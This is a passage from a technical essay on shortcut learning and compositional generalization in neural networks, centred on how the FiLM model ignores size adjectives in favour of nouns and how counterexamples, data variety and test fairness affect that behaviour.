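*HyperLex* (2016), which rated the relation on a scale instead of as yes or no, found the same pattern. Its trained models gave high scores even to "plant" and "animal", which clearly don't have that relation.

The score from such a habit depends on the test. If 80% of the pairs ending in "animal" are correct, always saying yes to them is right 80% of the time. If only 20% are correct, the same habit scores 20%, well below chance.

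Levy and colleagues proposed using entirely different words for training and testing, so that memorized facts about single words would not help. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* adopted this split but cautioned that, in practice, a system more often encounters a new pair in which it already knows one or both words. A test made up entirely of new words would leave out such pairs, including "small circle".

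## What changes when counterexamples are added

FiLM could ignore the adjective without penalty because the noun predicted it in every training sentence. In their follow-up, Pezzelle and Fernández added counterexamples (items on which the default gives the wrong answer) to the training data and measured how many it took to change the network's behavior.

### Making the counterexamples

They started with the same 8,000 training items, which describe circles and rectangles only as "big" and squares and triangles only as "small". In a chosen share of these items, they swapped the adjective and reversed the answer. For example, "The red circle is a big circle" (true) becomes "The red circle is a small circle" (false). The default gets the new item wrong.

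This gave them seven new training sets, with swaps in between 0.8% and 50% of the items. The pictures and the total number of items stayed the same, so extra data can't explain any improvement. Researchers who generate new pictures have to rule out this explanation another way. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a "random teacher", which accepts or rejects each generated image by chance. If images chosen by an informed teacher help more, the improvement must depend on which images are added as well as how many.

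Pezzelle and Fernández spread the swaps evenly over the four shapes and over true and false sentences. The smallest set has 64 swapped items, or 16 for each shape. They trained FiLM three times on each set, with 40 passes through the data.

Once "small circle" appears in training, even 16 times, it is rare rather than unseen. The experiment therefore measures how well FiLM learns from a few examples, which is a lesser achievement than compositional generalization. In a separate test, FiLM did not apply what it had learned about some shapes to shapes without counterexamples. I'll call the pairs in the unmodified training set the original pairs, and "small circle", "small rectangle", "big square" and "big triangle" the reverse pairs.

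### The scores

The table gives average accuracy over the three runs. The last column is for a third test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

| Swapped training items | Original pairs | Reverse pairs | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 64 (0.8%) | 84% | 27% | 54% |
| 128 (1.6%) | 83% | 44% | 65% |
| 256 (3.2%) | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| 512 (6.4%) | 75% | 65% | 71% |
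| 1,024 (12.8%) | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| 2,048 (25.6%) | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| 4,000 (50%) | 75% | 75% | 77% |

With 64 swapped items, the score on reverse pairs nearly doubled but stayed far below chance. It first rose above chance with 512 swapped items. Pezzelle and Fernández find this the most striking result, because a network that judged size perfectly and ignored the adjective would already get 93.6% of that training set right. Beyond 1,024 items, more swaps made no clear difference.

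The earlier estimate of how often a network follows its default falls from 100% with the original training set to about 84% with 64 swapped items, 59% with 128 and 20% with 512. The 59% is the least trustworthy, because the 44% score on the reverse pairs could also come from a network that guessed on most of them. The overall decline is much clearer than any single estimate.

FiLM also got worse overall when the number of swapped items rose from 128 to 256. Its accuracy on the original pairs fell by nine percentage points, while its accuracy on the reverse pairs hardly changed. There were only three runs per training set, so this may be partly due to chance.

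Accuracy on the original pairs was ten points lower when half the training items were swapped than when none were. Pezzelle and Fernández point out that the original training set had only four adjective-noun pairs to learn. With the swaps, FiLM had to learn eight pairs from the same number of sentences, and it could no longer answer correctly without using the adjective. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) similarly warns that too many edited photographs can reduce a model's accuracy on natural ones.

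More data removed this drawback. When FiLM trained on 16,000 items, half of them with reverse pairs, it scored 91% on original pairs, 90% on reverse pairs and 88% on the equal mix, so 75% was not the network's limit. With 8,000 items and 50% swaps, it did equally well on both kinds of pair, which suggests its remaining errors had little to do with the old default.

### Checking whether the network uses the adjective

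Accuracy is only indirect evidence about the adjective, so Pezzelle and Fernández also changed the sentences and looked inside the network.

One check deleted the adjective, leaving sentences such as "The white rectangle is a rectangle". Without counterexamples in training, the scores stayed at 85% on original pairs and 15% on reverse pairs. Some individual answers could still have changed, if as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

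After training with 50% swaps, deleting the adjective reduced the scores to 49% and 53%. If FiLM had still been using its old default, it would have scored well on the original pairs and badly on the reverse pairs. But the drop to chance is weak evidence of how well FiLM used the adjective when there was one, because even a person couldn't do better without it. "The white rectangle is a rectangle" is true whatever the rectangle's size.

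Pezzelle and Fernández also counted how often FiLM's answer changed when they kept the scene the same but used the other adjective, which should always change the answer. Without counterexamples in training, the answer almost never changed, but it changed more often as the share of swapped training items increased.

Because this check compares answers to individual items, errors can't cancel out as they can in the totals. The accuracy scores are still necessary, since a network that had learned "big" and "small" the wrong way round would change its answer every time and always be wrong. If a network never got both sentences right for the same scene, its scores on the original and reverse pairs would add up to at most 100%. With 50% swaps, FiLM's two scores add up to 150%, so if the two tests are equally difficult, it must have got both sentences right for at least half of the scenes.

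Counting changed predictions can also reveal shortcuts in image classifiers. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* reports that removing the people from photographs that contain both a person and a tennis racket changed the model's prediction about the racket 63% of the time. Those changes reveal a shortcut because the people shouldn't affect the prediction, unlike in the FiLM test, where the prediction should change and a shortcut keeps it the same.

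The input can't always be edited so cleanly. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first looks at existing training items that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label is not the one usually associated with it. If the classifier gives the associated label more often on these items than when the cue is absent, it may be relying on the cue. This screening needs such items, and FiLM's original training set contained no sentences that would separate the default from the intended rule.

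### What the sentence representations show

FiLM condenses each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the other two checks concern these lists. Pezzelle and Fernández took the lists for the 2,000 sentences in the mixed test from the best run for each training set. To plot them on a page, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists differ most.

Without counterexamples, the points formed four clusters, one for each shape, with "big" and "small" mixed within each cluster. With 64 swapped items, the "big" sentences began to separate from the "small" ones. With 128, the two groups were clearly separate, and with 50% swaps, the sentences differed most by adjective.

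The plot for the original training set captures only about 40% of the variation among the sentences, so it could miss a difference between "big" and "small" that lies in some other direction. A visible difference in a plot also doesn't mean that the rest of the network uses it well. With 128 swapped items, the adjectives were already well separated, yet FiLM scored only 44% on the reverse pairs.

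To measure the separation, Pezzelle and Fernández averaged the representations of all the "big" sentences, did the same for the "small" ones, and measured the similarity of the two averages across all 4,096 numbers. The two sets of sentences differ only in the adjective, so any difference between the averages must come from that word. Without counterexamples, the two averages were almost identical. Their similarity fell rapidly as the share of swaps increased, while the similarity between the averages for different shapes stayed roughly level.

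Averaging can also hide differences. If changing "big" to "small" shifted the representations of circle sentences one way and those of square sentences the opposite way, the averages might hardly change. This matters less for the original training set, because the network also gave almost the same answers with either adjective. I put the most weight on the count of changed answers, since it measures what the network does. The representations are more useful for seeing where the difference arises.

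### Why a few counterexamples have so much effect

A training item affects the network through its loss, the penalty for giving too little probability to the correct answer. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose FiLM has learned the default and gives 99% probability to the default's answer on every item. The loss is about 0.01 on an ordinary item, where that answer is correct, and about 4.6 on a counterexample, where the correct answer gets only 1%.

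When 64 of 8,000 items are counterexamples, they make up less than 1% of the data but nearly four-fifths of the total loss. Greater confidence increases this imbalance because it reduces the loss on ordinary items towards zero and raises the loss on counterexamples, so improving the default's size judgments can't remove the loss on counterexamples.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how, once a network can classify an item correctly by using one feature, that item provides little further signal for learning another. In one demonstration, a network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When horizontal position alone was enough, the network ignored vertical position, and neither longer training nor several standard adjustments changed this. When the researchers moved the groups slightly so that horizontal position no longer separated them completely, the network used both. The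 few points that horizontal position couldn't sort served as counterexamples, as "small circle" does for FiLM.

The theory behind that demonstration makes simplifying assumptions about very wide networks, so it explains FiLM only by analogy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a related asymmetry in how quickly a model moves towards the correct answer. This progress always slows down for items that agree with the shortcut, but it can speed up for items that conflict with the shortcut if the shortcut is strong enough.

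Besides the counterexamples, some borderline items also keep a loss. Because the threshold varies, even a perfect size check would get about 3% of the labels wrong, or roughly 240 of the 8,000. Making the answer depend on the adjective wouldn't correct those errors, but it would reduce the loss on all 64 swapped items.

FiLM could also have memorized the swapped items, since it was trained on each one 40 times. Memorization would remove the loss on those items and leave the default in place for new scenes. This may partly explain why 64 swapped items raised the score on reverse pairs to only 27%.

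Training can also be slow to replace a shortcut, even when relying on it continues to produce loss. In a toy experiment, *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) trained simple linear networks on data in which a shortcut gave the right answer most of the time and another feature allowed perfect accuracy. The networks tended to get stuck for many steps at the accuracy the shortcut alone would give.

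LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input usually gives the answer by itself. They proved that a small network learns the third input first. If the items on which the third input gives the wrong answer become rare enough as the total number of inputs grows, accuracy on those items tends to zero. If their share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

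So FiLM, too, may have kept some of its default after it began to use the adjective. Deleting the adjective would be a good test, but Pezzelle and Fernández report scores without it only for the training sets with no swaps and 50% swaps. The proof doesn't settle the question either, because its shortcut is a single input, whereas FiLM's default combines the noun with the object's size.

### How many counterexamples are enough

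A model already trained on language may need far fewer corrections than FiLM did, so the figure of 512 items isn't a general threshold.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model. They made 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule fitted the training sentences equally well. For example, the label might depend on whether the main verb ended in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) or on whether the sentence contained "the" (the surface rule). They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training items with sentences for which only the grammatical rule gave the right label.

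Models pretrained on a billion words began to favor the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the items were counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched to it. The standard RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, sometimes chose the grammatical rule without any counterexamples, though in one task it needed 0.1%.

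Most of the models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules when no easier rule was available, but they didn't tend to learn them when one was. Similarly, with 128 swapped items, FiLM represented the two adjectives differently but still did badly on reverse pairs.

The difficulty of the intended rule matters as well. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small networks to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check for the number 2. When the intended rule was equally simple, to check for the number 1, the networks learned it even with only one sequence containing a 2 but no 1 for every 10,000 containing both. When the rule was to find two identical numbers next to each other, the networks often stopped relying on the 2 without learning the rule, even when half the sequences containing a 2 had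 no such pair.

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, counterexamples making up as much as about 1% of the training data tended to move the networks from one crude rule to another, which improved accuracy on some kinds of item and reduced it on others. FiLM's drop between 128 and 256 swapped items looks a little like this, though those experiments used a different task and much more data.

The kind of counterexample also mattered. Training on sequences with a 2 but no identical neighbors helped the networks learn that a 2 didn't guarantee a positive answer. It helped much less with sequences that had identical neighbors but no 2, for which the correct answer was also positive. For the hardest rule, when the training data had almost no sequences with identical neighbors but no 2, adding more with a 2 but no identical neighbors didn't improve performance on them at all.

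Pezzelle and Fernández gave FiLM more favorable conditions. The network could already judge size, so it mainly had to connect that judgment to the adjective. The swapped items also included both true and false sentences for every shape. If every added sentence about a "small circle" had been false, FiLM could have learned to reject all such sentences without using the picture.

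## Why training settles on the noun, and whether the test is fair

A network that gave "big" and "small" their ordinary meanings would have scored exactly as well on the seen pairs as one that ignored them. The training score therefore can't explain why FiLM learned to ignore them. The test may also be unfair, because nothing in training penalized ignoring these words.

### Two rules for the same sentences

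On the hardest task, a network needs the noun to find the object and its reference set. After computing the threshold, it still needs the size that the sentence attributes to the object. It can get this from the adjective or, in the reduced dataset, from the noun it has already used.

| Pair | In training? | Adjective rule checks whether it is | Noun default checks whether it is |
|---|---|---|---|
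| big circle | yes | big | big |
| small square | yes | small | small |
| small circle | no | small | big |
| big square | no | big | small |

Rectangles follow the same pattern as circles, and triangles the same pattern as squares.

In the full dataset, each noun occurs equally often with both adjectives, so the adjective supplies one bit of information that the noun doesn't. In the reduced dataset it supplies none, so a model can ignore it without doing any worse in training. Ignoring the noun would make training performance much worse, because "big" still leaves two possible shapes.

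For each of the four unseen pairs, a network could check for big or for small, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit every training sentence. The adjective rule is right about all four unseen pairs, the noun default is wrong about all four, and the other 14 are right about some and wrong about others. In each run, Pezzelle and Fernández kept the version of the network that scored best on the validation sentences, but those contained only the seen pairs, so they couldn't separate the 16 rules either.

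Yet all three networks ended up close to the noun default. Something about how networks learn must have favored it.

### Which of two sufficient features a network learns

A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the answer. Research on why networks prefer one feature to another mostly uses artificial data, where researchers can set how informative each feature is.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when any one of several features is enough to tell two classes apart. They called a feature simpler if the boundary separating the classes needed fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, each item was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers was also sufficient by itself, but the classes alternated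 in five bands along it, so separating them took four cuts.

To find out which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a number's values across the test items, so that they no longer went with the right class. Shuffling the first number reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together made essentially no difference. Networks trained on pictures in which a handwritten zero always appeared above a car and a handwritten one above a truck also relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Deleting the adjective from FiLM's test sentences is a similar check to the shuffling, and it had a similar result.

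The networks still relied on the simple feature when this reduced their accuracy, in a version where that feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones could give 100%.

This doesn't obviously explain the noun default, because the adjective rule looks simpler. It links two adjectives to two size checks, whereas the noun default links four nouns to the same two checks. But the network has to process the noun anyway. In FiLM, each noun must already change the scales and shifts so that the right shape stands out, and those changes could also reverse the size check for squares and triangles. To use the adjective, the network must let one more word affect the result. This is a plausible reason why the default is easy to learn, but Pezzelle and Fernández didn't test it.

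*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers gave networks a list of 100 numbers that mixed two hidden features, and made one feature more available by multiplying its contribution.

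When both features pointed to the right class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. They could also rely too much on a feature that was right only 85% of the time if its contribution was 64 times as large. Hermann and colleagues measured this excess by subtracting the best possible classifier's reliance from the network's, because the two features were correlated and even that classifier would make some use of the weaker one. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

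The pattern also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape encoded one of the features. An image-recognition network relied more on the larger shape. When that shape was four times the size of the other, the network favored it even if the smaller one was the better guide.

In the seen pairs, the noun and the adjective predict equally well which size to check, so which one the network relies on would depend on availability. The noun is probably more available because the network must extract it anyway and the template repeats it, as in "The red circle is a big circle". Hermann and colleagues describe repetition as one way to make a feature more available. Using a template without the repetition, such as "The red circle is big", would be a simple way to test whether it matters.

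A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), varied how often a shortcut agreed with the correct label and found that the shortcut's availability rose with agreement, so availability and agreement are not fully independent in practice. This does not affect the seen pairs, because both words predict the right check every time.

Learning can also be treated as compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) counts the total bits needed to describe a rule and then to describe the labels using that rule. A complex rule takes more bits to state but can save bits on the labels, and this saving grows with the amount of data. The theory therefore predicts that a learner will switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to state the rule. On a partly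 synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed in the same way as those of an ideal compressor.

On the seen pairs, the two rules describe the labels equally well however many sentences there are, so more data of the same kind would never favor the adjective, but counterexamples would. With 64 counterexamples among 8,000 items, describing the labels would take about 540 more bits using a network that judged size perfectly but ignored the adjective than using one that took the adjective into account. Each further batch with the same mix would add to the difference.

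### Why a lopsided training set can help

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where the best training set does not have equal numbers of counterexamples and ordinary items.

Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. Chou and Hoang varied the share of the 16,384 training items on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and tested the networks on 2,048 items where it was always wrong. A run counted as successful if the network got all 2,048 right at any of the regular checks during training.

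| Training items on which the shortcut works | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A training set dominated by the shortcut was by far the best for the larger network but the worst for the smaller one, whose accuracy on the test items stayed near zero. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

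Chou and Hoang's explanation, which they call shortcut saturation, relies on the same imbalance in the loss that gives a few counterexamples so much effect. In the larger network, the 10% of items that contradicted the shortcut ended up with about 17 times as much influence as the other 90%, as measured by the size of the weight changes computed from each group. Its first layer could keep the shortcut while its second learned to add up the numbers. The smaller network had a similar though weaker imbalance, about nine to one, but apparently lacked the capacity for both rules.

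When the shortcut worked on exactly half the items, it carried no information and neither group came to dominate. In that case, the larger network never learned the sum, but it didn't rely on the shortcut either.

Chou and Hoang present this explanation as consistent with their measurements, but they haven't confirmed it by direct intervention. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score in the most lopsided setting, but 15 of those later slipped back towards the shortcut. Imbalance helped in four versions of the task. A second layer helped in some but not in all of them, and in one version a one-layer network did best. When the numbers only went up to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs despite an even split.

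FiLM did well with an even split too, so the failure at 50% is probably because it is hard to learn whether a sum is odd or even. Even the most lopsided of these training sets contained about 1,600 counterexamples, whereas the seen pairs contain none. A network can therefore become fully confident in the noun default, with no training examples left to push it away from that default.

### The fairness objection

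The following argument would excuse the networks:

1. A test of generalization is fair only if the training data support the generalization it requires.
2. The seen pairs fit the noun default as well as they fit the adjective rule, so they don't support one over the other.
3. Failure on the unseen pairs therefore shows no defect in the networks.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) make the general demand for fair tests precise. They argue that unless a test is guaranteed to be fair, nobody can tell whether a model failed because of its own limits or because of a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

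Their definition starts with a tree of steps. The words are at the bottom, each step combines the results of the steps below it, and the top step gives the answer. They then imagine a simple learner that already has the tree and is told the correct output of every step for every training item. It only memorizes which inputs to each step give which output. A training set is fair if this learner would master the whole task from it. This is guaranteed if every input that each step could receive occurs at that step in at least one training item.

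A fair training set can still leave out many combinations. Geiger and colleagues give an example with eight sentences of the form "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B", where A and B are each either true or false. Training needs only four of them, chosen so that "not" is applied to both a true and a false input, and "if" to all four combinations of truth values. From what follows "then", the "if" step receives only a truth value, so it doesn't matter whether that value came from a true statement or from the negation of a false one. The learner can work out the other four sentences from this.

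The size task can satisfy this condition, depending on the tree. Suppose one step uses the picture, the color and the noun to decide whether the object is big for its shape, and the last step combines that yes or no with the adjective. The last step has only four possible inputs, and the seen pairs contain all of them:

| Adjective | Big for its shape? | Correct answer | Example in training |
|---|---|---|---|
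| big | yes | true | "big circle", said of a big circle |
| big | no | false | "big circle", said of a small circle |
| small | yes | false | "small square", said of a big square |
| small | no | true | "small square", said of a small square |

A learner with this tree would judge "small circle" correctly without having seen the phrase, as long as it could judge size. It wouldn't if the tree instead combined the adjective and noun into a phrase before comparing the phrase with the picture, because training covers only four of the eight possible inputs to the step that forms phrases.

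The sentences meet Geiger and colleagues' condition, which requires only that one suitable tree exists. The training procedure is not fair by their standard, because they say that any model compared with their learner should also receive the correct output of every step, and FiLM received only "true" or "false". Those labels didn't indicate whether the circle was big, or that this question was separate from the adjective.

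Training on intermediate results can make a large difference. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers to apply two or more operations in a row to a string of letters, then tested them on withheld sequences of operations. In one set of tasks, each operation replaced letters according to its own random table. Transformers trained only on the final result scored 0% on new sequences, even those with just two operations. Transformers that also learned to produce the intermediate results were almost perfect. FiLM's training resembles training on the final result alone, so a fairer version of the size test might add a label for whether the object is big for its shape.

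Given this objection, the unseen pairs are better evidence of what FiLM learns without guidance than of an inability to learn "small". FiLM did learn the word once it had counterexamples. A learner that kept the size judgment separate from the adjective would have succeeded with the same sentences, but none of the three networks did this. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one expects a network to start with this tendency or learn it from data. Pezzelle and Fernández suggest that it might need to be built in.

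Unfair data can't fully explain failures of this kind. Geiger and colleagues built inference datasets that provably met their standard of fairness, using sentences with words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not". The usual neural networks still failed to generalize. Only models designed specifically for the task did well, and even they made mistakes.

Others reject the demand itself as too strong. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that Geiger and colleagues state a sufficient condition for fairness but later describe it as a minimal requirement. A test that doesn't meet a sufficient condition may still be fair. They also argue that human readers can understand a long and unusual subject at the start of a sentence even if they have never seen one built that way.

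Their experiments add a better reason to doubt the strict standard. The task was to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as the object of a sentence, and the test used them as the subject. This is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition, because the step that joins a subject to a verb never received such a phrase in training. Transformers at first reached only 1.7% accuracy. But when the training sentences contained more kinds of noun phrase, the same kind of network reached 92.4%, even though phrases like "a cat on a mat" still never appeared as subjects. The data therefore supported the generalization without supplying every input to every step.

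For a test with withheld combinations, we can reasonably require only that the training data support the intended rule by making it the more sensible choice. The data can't rule out every alternative, because even after training on seven of the eight adjective-noun pairs, a network could treat the last one as an exception without contradicting anything it had learned. The seen pairs hardly make the intended rule the more sensible choice. An experiment in Pezzelle and Fernández's follow-up comes closer to meeting this standard.

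### Both adjectives for two of the shapes

In this experiment, Pezzelle and Fernández again used 8,000 training items but varied the adjective for half of the shapes. FiLM trained on 1,000 sentences each about a "big circle", a "small circle", a "big triangle" and a "small triangle". Squares and rectangles each kept a single adjective, with 2,000 sentences about a "small square" and 2,000 about a "big rectangle".

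For circles and triangles, the network now had to use the adjective. It had 4,000 sentences from which to learn that "big" and "small" require opposite answers. If it had learned this as a fact about the adjectives, the network could have applied it to squares and rectangles too.

The model scored only 22% on "big square" and 23% on "small rectangle", the two pairs it had never seen. On the original test of seen pairs, it scored 81%, averaged over three runs. It averaged 64% across all four reverse pairs because two of them were no longer new.

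These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the four reverse pairs are equally common in the test, as the balanced design implies, scores of 22% and 23% on two of them would limit the average to 61%, even with perfect scores on the other two. The individual pair scores and the average may come from different selections of runs. An error of a few points wouldn't affect the conclusion, because 22% and 23% are both far below 50%.

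Deleting the adjective led to the same conclusion. In the best run, FiLM's scores fell to chance on circles and triangles but stayed the same on squares and rectangles. The same network had learned to use the adjective for two nouns and ignore it for the other two.

This weakens the fairness objection without removing it. The training sentences still fit more than one rule, because a network can use the adjective for circles and triangles and keep a default for squares and rectangles. But only two pairs are now missing, so four rules fit instead of 16, and the intended one is the simplest because it treats all four nouns alike. FiLM could already distinguish "big" from "small" and make its answer depend on the difference. It only needed to do this for every noun, but training didn't push it to, because ignoring the adjective still caused no errors on squares and rectangles.

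### Whether two shapes are enough

The adjective changed the answer for two nouns and never varied for the other two, so the evidence for a general conclusion about adjectives was narrow and divided. A learner that tracked frequencies might even find the absence of "big square" meaningful, because all 2,000 sentences about squares said "small". That would be a reason to expect the phrase to be rare, but not to answer "true" when someone calls a small square big.

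Results from Moisio and colleagues suggest that the number of different nouns may matter more than the number of sentences. They use "type diversity" to mean the number of ways expressions of one type are built in the training data. "A cat" and "a cat on a mat" count as two ways of building a noun phrase, while "a cat" and "a dog" count as one because only the words differ.

In the translation task, they added new ways of building noun phrases step by step:

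| Added to the training sentences (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Accuracy on "a cat on a mat" as subject |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

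The verb tenses served as a check because they make the sentences more varied without adding anything to the noun phrases. The small gain that followed was well within the variation between runs. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement either. When Moisio and colleagues enlarged the training set in the first row by 60%, using new words in the old sentence patterns, accuracy did not change.

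A second experiment is closer to the case of single words. The networks translated commands such as "look left twice" into sequences of actions. In training, "jump" appeared only as a command by itself, and the networks were then tested on longer commands containing it. Three other verbs appeared in longer commands during training, and the researchers added made-up verbs that were used the same way. In the training sets with the fewest kinds of sentence structure, accuracy on longer commands with "jump" rose from 3% with 10 added verbs to 93% with 90. The training sets were roughly the same size, so the gain didn't come from extra data.

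By that standard, four shapes are very few, and only two of them show the contrast. The comparison is imperfect because verbs and size adjectives pose different problems, the networks had different designs, and "jump" had no default that gave wrong answers. Still, it makes it unsafe to conclude from the mixed training that FiLM can never learn an adjective that works for any noun. The experiment shows only that two nouns weren't enough. A version with 50 shapes, 48 of which appeared with both adjectives, would be a much better test. Studies of networks that classify images have varied the training combinations in a similar way.

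How words are combined in training matters, as well as how many there are. Pruthi and colleagues define module coverage as how closely the training and test data match in where each operation appears and which operations are next to it. When they made some operations common in one position in training but rare there in the test, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, even for the transformers that had learned to produce intermediate results.

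If words are treated as operations, the training set and the unseen test in the original size experiment differ only in how they pair adjectives with nouns. Each word occurs in the same position and equally often in both sets, but the sets share no pairs, so the mismatch in pairs is as large as possible. Withholding random pairs from a larger vocabulary would have left every noun with several adjectives in training.

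Pruthi and colleagues also found that a test can be too easy if its sequences of operations have the same effect as sequences used in training. They call this composition equivalence. For example, sorting a string of letters and then removing the consonants gives the same result as removing the consonants first and then sorting. A transformer trained only on final results can therefore succeed on a sequence it hasn't seen by reproducing what it learned for an equivalent one. For sequences of six operations, accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% to 80% when all of them were.

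The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters. Pruthi and colleagues trained it further to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially on programs that did the same job as those in the extra training, but only minimally on others.

The size test doesn't have this weakness. Judging whether a circle is small is a different task from judging any of the four seen pairs, and its correct answers are the opposite of those for "big circle". The unseen pairs are therefore a demanding test, because they require something new. Given these experiments, one would also expect a network trained only on final answers to fail it, as FiLM did.

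### The comparison with four-year-olds

Pezzelle and Fernández support their conclusion by comparing the networks with children. By their account, four-year-olds in a study by Barner and Snedeker (2008) judged whether some of the objects in a group were "tall" or "short". The children used the noun to decide which objects to compare, and worked out from the sizes of those objects how tall one had to be to count as "tall". They could do this even with nouns they had just learned.

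This is good evidence that size adjectives can be learned in a form that carries over to new nouns. It is a less convincing benchmark for FiLM, because the children's prior experience was very different. By age four, a child has presumably heard "big", "small", "tall" and "short" with a great many nouns, and has heard many of those nouns with both adjectives in a pair. FiLM began with no word meanings and was trained on four nouns, each with one adjective. The children therefore had far more type diversity, which may matter for them as it did for the transformers.

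The tests differ too. The children had no habit to overcome because the noun was new to them, whereas FiLM was tested on a familiar noun that had always required the opposite check. The children's task is closer to introducing a fifth shape with a new name, though FiLM would first need some way to learn which shape the name referred to.

Children may also use a simpler rule at first. Pezzelle and Fernández cite Clark's (1970) proposal that young children initially use words like "big" as if they meant "biggest", and they removed the largest and smallest objects from their harder tests with that shortcut in mind. If Clark was right, success at age four comes after a good deal of learning, and it is weak evidence of what a child would conclude from a few thousand sentences with one adjective per noun.

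A closer comparison would teach children two invented size words and four invented nouns, with each noun always paired with the same size word, and then swap the pairings. The children would still have one advantage, because they already know that size words tend to come in opposites and apply to all sorts of things, while FiLM would have to learn both facts from the training sentences.

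## Variety of combinations against amount of data

Training FiLM on more sentences about big circles and small squares wouldn't have led it to use the adjective, but training it on more shapes that each appeared with both adjectives might have. Researchers can separate the effects of variety and amount by changing one at a time, either spreading a fixed number of training items over more pairings or collecting more items for the same pairings.

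### One partner or many

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, kept the number of items fixed. Their dataset, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), pairs small pictures of five randomly placed symbols with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an A to the left of a B?" The 36 symbols (the letters and the ten digits) and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

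In training, each symbol has a set number of partners. With one partner, every question that begins with A ends with the same symbol, say B, but may use any of the four relations. This leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. With 18 partners, there are 2,592 training questions. Every training set has a million items, so each question appears with about 7,000 pictures in the one-partner version and fewer than 400 in the 18-partner version. Any benefit from more partners would therefore come despite fewer examples of each question.

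When each symbol has only one partner in training, the first symbol reveals the second, much as the noun revealed the adjective in the size experiment. A network could learn to look for B whenever it reads "A" and never use the last word. On new pairs, this shortcut shouldn't push the score as far below chance as FiLM's default did. Asked about A and F, the network would look for B, which usually isn't in the picture, so its answer would be mostly unrelated to the correct one rather than the opposite of it.

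The pictures rule out some cruder shortcuts. Both symbols in the question always appear, and when the answer is "no", each of them is still in the relation asked about with some other symbol. So noticing that something is to the right of the A isn't enough to answer the question.

FiLM and MAC, another general-purpose network for visual questions, both got more than 99% right when they trained on all the pairs. With one partner per symbol, FiLM averaged 65% on new pairs and MAC 86%. Both improved with more partners, but even with 18, some runs got about 2% of the questions wrong. Bahdanau and colleagues count this as a failure because the questions are so simple.

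Three of MAC's 15 one-partner runs were about 99.5% correct, while the other 12 did much worse with the same kind of training data. The random starting point therefore determined whether MAC learned a rule that worked for new pairs. In the three successful runs, one of the network's processing steps concentrated on the first symbol and another on the second. FiLM never learned such a rule and made about 30% errors in every run.

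### How the parts fit together

A neural module network builds a separate network for each question from smaller trainable parts called modules. Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules, one for each of the two symbols and one for the relation, and connected them in different ways.

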